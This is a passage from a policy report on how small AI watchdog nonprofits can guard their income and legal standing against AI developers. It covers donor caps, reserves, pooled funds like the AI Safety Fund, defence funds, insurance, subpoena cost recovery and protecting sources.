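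Media Matters' victory over the FTC would be little use against OpenAI. The First Amendment restricts the government, so a watchdog generally can't use it to sue a private company for retaliation. The watchdog can still cite it when the company asks a court to enforce a subpoena, but by then the subpoena may already have scared off sources and partners.

The difference in size matters most if a developer goes further and sues. Media Matters could lay off staff and keep publishing, and two large law firms, Covington & Burling and Susman Godfrey, represented it when it first sued the FTC. A group with one or two employees could not survive the same cuts. None of the four AI watchdogs is known to have faced such a suit, but some do work that could attract one. If the Midas Project urged a Texas company to stop buying a developer's models, for example, the developer could use O'Connor's reasoning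 to sue in Texas, where California's anti-SLAPP law would probably not protect the group.

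## Ways to protect watchdogs' income and legal position

A watchdog can't stop a developer from suing or subpoenaing it, but it can limit how much of its income comes from any one funder, arrange in advance for someone to pay its lawyers, and decide what records to keep about its sources.

### How much one donor should give

Suppose a watchdog raises and spends $500,000 a year. One donor gives 60 percent of that, or $300,000, and eight others give 5 percent each, or $25,000. If the largest donor leaves, income falls to $200,000 a year. If the group kept spending at the same rate, it would be short by $25,000 a month.

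A six-month reserve, meaning savings equal to six months of spending, would be $250,000. It would cover that gap for ten months, and for much longer if the departing donor had given less:

| Share of income lost | Income left | Monthly gap | Months the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $200,000 | $25,000 | 10 |
| 25% | $375,000 | $10,417 | 24 |
| 5% | $475,000 | $2,083 | 120 |

A grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months, so ten months would give the group about one chance to replace the money.

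The group would need five years to build the reserve if it saved a tenth of its income each year. A very small group may not be able to save at all. Tyler Johnston told Field that the Midas Project's tax return showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year.

A cap on any one funder's share of income would reduce the damage from losing a donor, but it can be expensive. If the eight smaller donors still gave $200,000 between them, the group could accept only about $66,700 from its largest donor under a 25 percent cap. It would have to turn down more than $233,000 and shrink its budget by almost half. A new group would do better to treat the cap as a target for its third or fourth year.

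The group should also count related donors as one. Jaan Tallinn, for example, has ties to two of Encode's funders, and both might have less to give if he lost his fortune or his interest in AI.

### Raising the money from the public

To cover a watchdog's $500,000 annual budget, 10,000 people would have to give $50 each. About that many signed the open letter to OpenAI that the Midas Project helped organize, but most people who sign a letter don't donate. If one in a hundred signers gave $50, the watchdog would raise about $5,000.

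Ekō gets most of its money from small online donations, so they can sustain a group that runs popular consumer campaigns. A group that compares system cards with safety frameworks would find it harder to raise money this way. No single $50 donor can threaten a watchdog's independence, but a group that relies on thousands of them has a reason to choose targets the public already dislikes. It would also have many more names to protect if a company subpoenaed its donor list.

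### Which donors to refuse, and which to name

METR and the Midas Project, which ban funding from AI companies, could extend their bans to those companies' outside investors. Such a rule can be expensive, though. Encode might have lost the $766,000 connected to Tallinn if it had adopted one.

Such a rule will also become harder to write. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public that month (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Once these shares trade on a stock exchange, ordinary retirement funds will hold them, so a ban on all shareholders would exclude much of the public. A watchdog could instead refuse donors who own more than 1 percent of a developer or keep more than a tenth of their wealth in its shares. It would have to ask donors about their investments and trust the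 answers.

Encode already names its institutional funders. If it also disclosed its large individual donors and any relevant investments, it would meet most of OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary's demand for transparency. A conflict-of-interest policy costs little, and SaferAI could use one to explain how it treats companies it has advised. These steps help readers judge a group's findings but don't make the group less dependent on its donors.

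### Longer grants and endowments

A funder that promises a watchdog three years of general support gives up the option of cutting its funding in the second year over a finding the funder dislikes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives general support but doesn't promise to renew it. SaferAI's European contract lasts three years but pays only for specified work.

A long grant commitment mainly disadvantages the funder, which can't easily move the money if the watchdog's work gets worse. Pressure can also return when the grant is about to end. A watchdog with three such grants would be safer if they ended in different years.

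An endowment would let a watchdog fund itself from investment returns instead of depending on donors to renew their support. If it withdrew 4 percent a year, it would need $12.5 million to produce $500,000. None of the four watchdogs appears to have an endowment, and donors who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have little reason to lock up money for decades. The watchdog would also need to choose its investments carefully to avoid owning part of the industry it monitors, since a fund that tracks the US stock market holds shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia.

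### What happened to the AI Safety Fund

In a pooled fund, many donors pay into one account and someone else chooses the recipients. If that person is independent, a company can help pay for scrutiny without choosing who does it.

The AI Safety Fund is the best-known pool of this kind that includes industry money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, along with Tallinn and three philanthropic organizations: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which large developers work together on safety. The Forum described the fund as "administered independently" by Meridian Prime in an early version of its *AI Safety Fund* page.

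The fund lost that independence when the Frontier Model Forum took over its management from the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. All six board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work for AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There is no sign that they have interfered with a grant, but the arrangement no longer prevents it.

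The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The Frontier Model Forum said in its December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that it had chosen the second group from more than 100 proposals. That group included FAR.AI and SecureBio, SaferAI's partners in the European contract. All 11 projects were technical research, such as tests of whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and none checked whether a developer had kept its promises.

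According to the same notice, the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. A watchdog looking for general support is therefore unlikely to get any of it. The Forum did not say how much was left, but it puts the whole fund at $12 million in its annual report, so the two rounds would leave at most about $2.8 million before administrative costs.

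One advantage of a pooled fund over a direct gift is that Anthropic and OpenAI would both object if it paid for attacks on only one of them. But both companies have an interest in avoiding criticism of the whole industry, and pooling their money doesn't change that. Companies could reduce the problem by paying several years' contributions in advance, keeping their staff off the selection panel and naming a backup administrator, which the AI Safety Fund would have needed by its second year.

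The OpenAI Foundation would be a poor substitute. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that all but one of the organization's board members also sit on the company's board, and that it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year because it isn't legally a foundation.

### Free lawyers and a shared defence fund

Encode had free lawyers for its subpoena, but a small group shouldn't have to find them after a subpoena arrives. Journalists have standing networks that provide free legal help, such as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A similar network for AI watchdogs could recruit law firms in advance and check them for conflicts of interest, since a firm generally can't oppose its own client and the large developers employ many of the biggest firms.

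Volunteer lawyers may struggle with a dispute that lasts for years. A legal defence fund, which collects money in advance to pay lawyers, would be more dependable, but none appears to exist for AI watchdogs.

Legal Voice, a women's rights group in Washington State, put its expenses from fighting a subpoena at about $108,700, not counting its appeal. The subpoena came from pharmacists who had sued over state rules that required them to dispense emergency contraception. Legal Voice had helped draft the rules. If the seven nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed had each spent as much, the total would have been about $761,000. A fund that paid only for a written objection and some negotiation could have helped all seven for far less.

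Whoever runs the fund would have to choose which groups to defend, and its largest donors might influence the choice. Even with the fund, staff would still spend days searching their messages.

### Insurance and its exclusions

Media-liability insurance typically pays the cost of a legal defence, as well as damages up to a limit. The group pays a yearly premium and the first part of each claim. The Midas Project couldn't get cover, so insurance may be unavailable to the groups that most need it.

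A group's insurance may not cover a legal dispute. Policies differ, but many exclude deliberate wrongdoing, breach of contract and disputes that the group knew about when it applied. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate partly for breaking X's terms of service, which an insurer might have treated as a contract claim. A subpoena isn't a claim for damages, so a policy may pay nothing towards answering one unless the group has bought that cover separately.

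The best time for a watchdog to buy liability insurance is before it first accuses a large company. Many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the group must also keep renewing. Watchdogs that insurers refuse could try to insure one another, as some nonprofits do, but a pool of a few groups with the same powerful opponents would be risky.

### What Legal Voice recovered

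*Legal Voice v. Stormans Inc* (Tashima, 2013), which Legal Voice won, is the leading ruling on the rule that protects outsiders from significant compliance costs. The opinion also cites an earlier case in which the court thought $9,000 might be enough to count as significant.

The later award shows how little of a legal bill the rule covers. Legal Voice asked for nearly $260,000, including the cost of its appeal. Leighton (2015), in *Stormans Incorporated et al v. Selecky et al*, divided the expenses like this:

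| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expenses claimed before the appeal | $108,715 |
| Cost of complying, as the judge calculated it | $16,898 |
| Part Legal Voice had to bear | $5,000 |
| Part the pharmacists had to repay | $11,898 |
| Lawyers' fees awarded for the appeal | $103,868 |

Legal Voice recovered about 11 percent of the expenses it had claimed before the appeal. Judge Leighton reduced the amount mainly because the rule covers lawyers' work reviewing and producing documents, but not their work fighting the subpoena. He also thought some of the hours were excessive. The award came in January 2015, more than six years after the court first ordered Legal Voice to produce anything. By then the two sides had filed more than 50 briefs and supporting documents on the scope of the subpoena alone. Leighton blamed both sides for turning a small dispute into an expensive one.

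The judge made Legal Voice bear $5,000 of its compliance costs because it had an interest in the outcome, could afford to pay and was involved in a case of public importance. Encode would probably have faced a similar argument, since it had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. The Midas Project had not filed a brief and had much less money, so it would have had a better claim to full repayment of its compliance costs.

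The rule gave neither group anything in practice, because no court ordered them to hand over documents. A court can penalize the sender of a subpoena by making it pay lawyers' fees. Tashima wrote that demanding too much isn't always enough to justify that penalty, though sending a subpoena in bad faith can be.

Watchdogs can improve their chances of recovering subpoena costs. Keller and Heckman's *Litigation Alert* recommends estimating the cost early, asking the other side to pay and keeping a record of expenses. Objecting on time can also matter, since a federal court in New Jersey held in 2004 that an outsider that missed the deadline to object could not recover its lawyers' fees, according to a case summary published by US Courts. Results also depend on the judge, since Law360's *Fresh Takes on Seeking Costs and Fees Under Rule 45* (2019) describes wide differences in how courts apply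 the rule.

### Attempts to change the subpoena rules

Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt, suggested a broader remedy five months before OpenAI subpoenaed Encode. His *Proposed Amendment to Rule of Civil Procedure 45* (2025), submitted to the federal courts' rules committee, proposed that the side sending a subpoena pay all the costs of a recipient outside the lawsuit. He argued that people ask for too much when somebody else pays. He also thought the 1938 rule had usually covered outsiders' costs, because witnesses brought their papers to court in person and received a fee and travel money.

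The committee dropped the idea on October 24, 2025, two weeks after Nathan Calvin made his subpoena public. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* (Vance, 2025) gives the committee's reasons. People who pay their own costs have a reason to be frugal, and full repayment would lead to arguments about which costs were necessary and how to bill for employees' time. Deciding who counts as an outsider could also be hard when companies own parts of one another.

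The frugality argument makes sense for a hospital or an internet provider that receives many subpoenas, but it is weaker for a group with one employee, which has good reason to finish quickly and get back to work. A narrower rule could have covered only small nonprofits, up to a fixed amount, but the committee was considering a general principle and Fitzpatrick had not drafted a text.

At the same meeting, the committee dropped a proposal from Lawyers for Civil Justice, an advocacy group, that would have required anyone sending a subpoena to protect the personal information they received. Members agreed that security mattered but feared the requirement would cause new disputes and delays.

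The subpoena rules that moved forward in April 2026 concern remote testimony and process servers (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Backs Legal Finance Project, Subpoena Rules*). One draft would let a server deliver a subpoena without handing over the witness fee at the same time. None of these rules would have narrowed OpenAI's requests or made OpenAI pay the recipients' lawyers.

The committee also agreed to work on disclosure rules for people who finance lawsuits. Depending on the wording, these rules might apply to a defence fund that paid a watchdog's lawyers, so its donors' names might not stay private.

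### Keeping sources out of the files

A protective order lets a judge limit who sees documents in a lawsuit, for example by restricting them to the other side's outside lawyers. Such an order would have kept the names in Johnston's files from OpenAI's executives, but not from its outside lawyers.

Protection can also weaken later. Vance notes that a party needs a stronger reason to keep a document secret once it is part of a court filing. A name kept confidential in discovery could therefore become public if a lawyer used the document containing it to support an argument. Hackers could also expose court records, even sealed ones.

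A watchdog can better protect its sources' names by never writing them down. It can also agree with a source in advance on what to record, keep identities apart from interview notes and delete routine messages on a fixed schedule. It has to do this before it has reason to expect a legal dispute. Once a subpoena arrives, deleting the messages it covers could lead to penalties or even criminal charges. The Decoder reports that Jason Kwon of OpenAI described the company's subpoenas as part of preserving evidence, so a recipient who deleted files afterwards would have risked serious penalties.

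Even when deleting records is legal, it can hurt a watchdog that is later accused of defamation and needs its notes to prove that a claim was true. It makes sense to keep the documents behind each published finding and delete scheduling messages and names that nobody needs.

In Legal Voice's case, the court made the group produce its communications with the officials who wrote the pharmacy rules, but not its internal discussions of those communications. A court might have applied the same distinction to Encode if OpenAI had shown that the SB 53 messages were relevant. A group that lobbies should therefore assume that an opponent may read its messages to legislators.

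### Public money and official investigators

Governments could take over part of the watchdogs' work. An attorney general can demand the internal tests that the Midas Project could not see, and a developer can't dismiss that demand as easily as a critic's post. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, and California followed with an investigative subpoena in the autumn. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

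These investigations follow officials' priorities. Lyn's account of the 42 states' demand mentions advertising, health data, children, older users and chatbots that flatter people, but not safety frameworks. California's subpoena concerns cybersecurity and followed an attack that was already public. Small breaches, such as a missing risk tier, may go unnoticed unless a private group looks for them. The California Department of Justice asks the public to report cybersecurity incidents and risks, so watchdogs can send their findings there.

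Public grants could pay for that routine checking, which SaferAI's European contract does not cover. A state could also spend its fines on monitoring. The maximum fine for the three violations the Midas Project alleged in September is $3 million, which would fund a group with a $500,000 annual budget for six years. But a group funded by fines would have a financial reason to accuse companies, so it should not decide whether they had broken the law.

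Government money would also make watchdogs dependent on officials, who lose elections and change policy. California says it has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. If a later attempt succeeded, a watchdog paid to check compliance with SB 53 might lose both its work and its income. It might also avoid criticizing the agency that paid it, much as Media Matters dropped a story about the Federal Trade Commission while the agency was investigating the group.

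The Supreme Court has given nonprofits some protection against hostile officials. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, which Media Matters cited against the Federal Trade Commission, a state attorney general had subpoenaed a nonprofit pregnancy center for its donors' identities. The court ruled unanimously for the nonprofit on April 29, 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains that the group could go to federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the subpoena. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) note in *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the subpoena had already harmed the group because the demand alone would deter donors.

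That ruling came after OpenAI's subpoenas and concerned a state official, not a private company. But a watchdog could still cite its reasoning if a developer asked a court to enforce a demand for donors' names.
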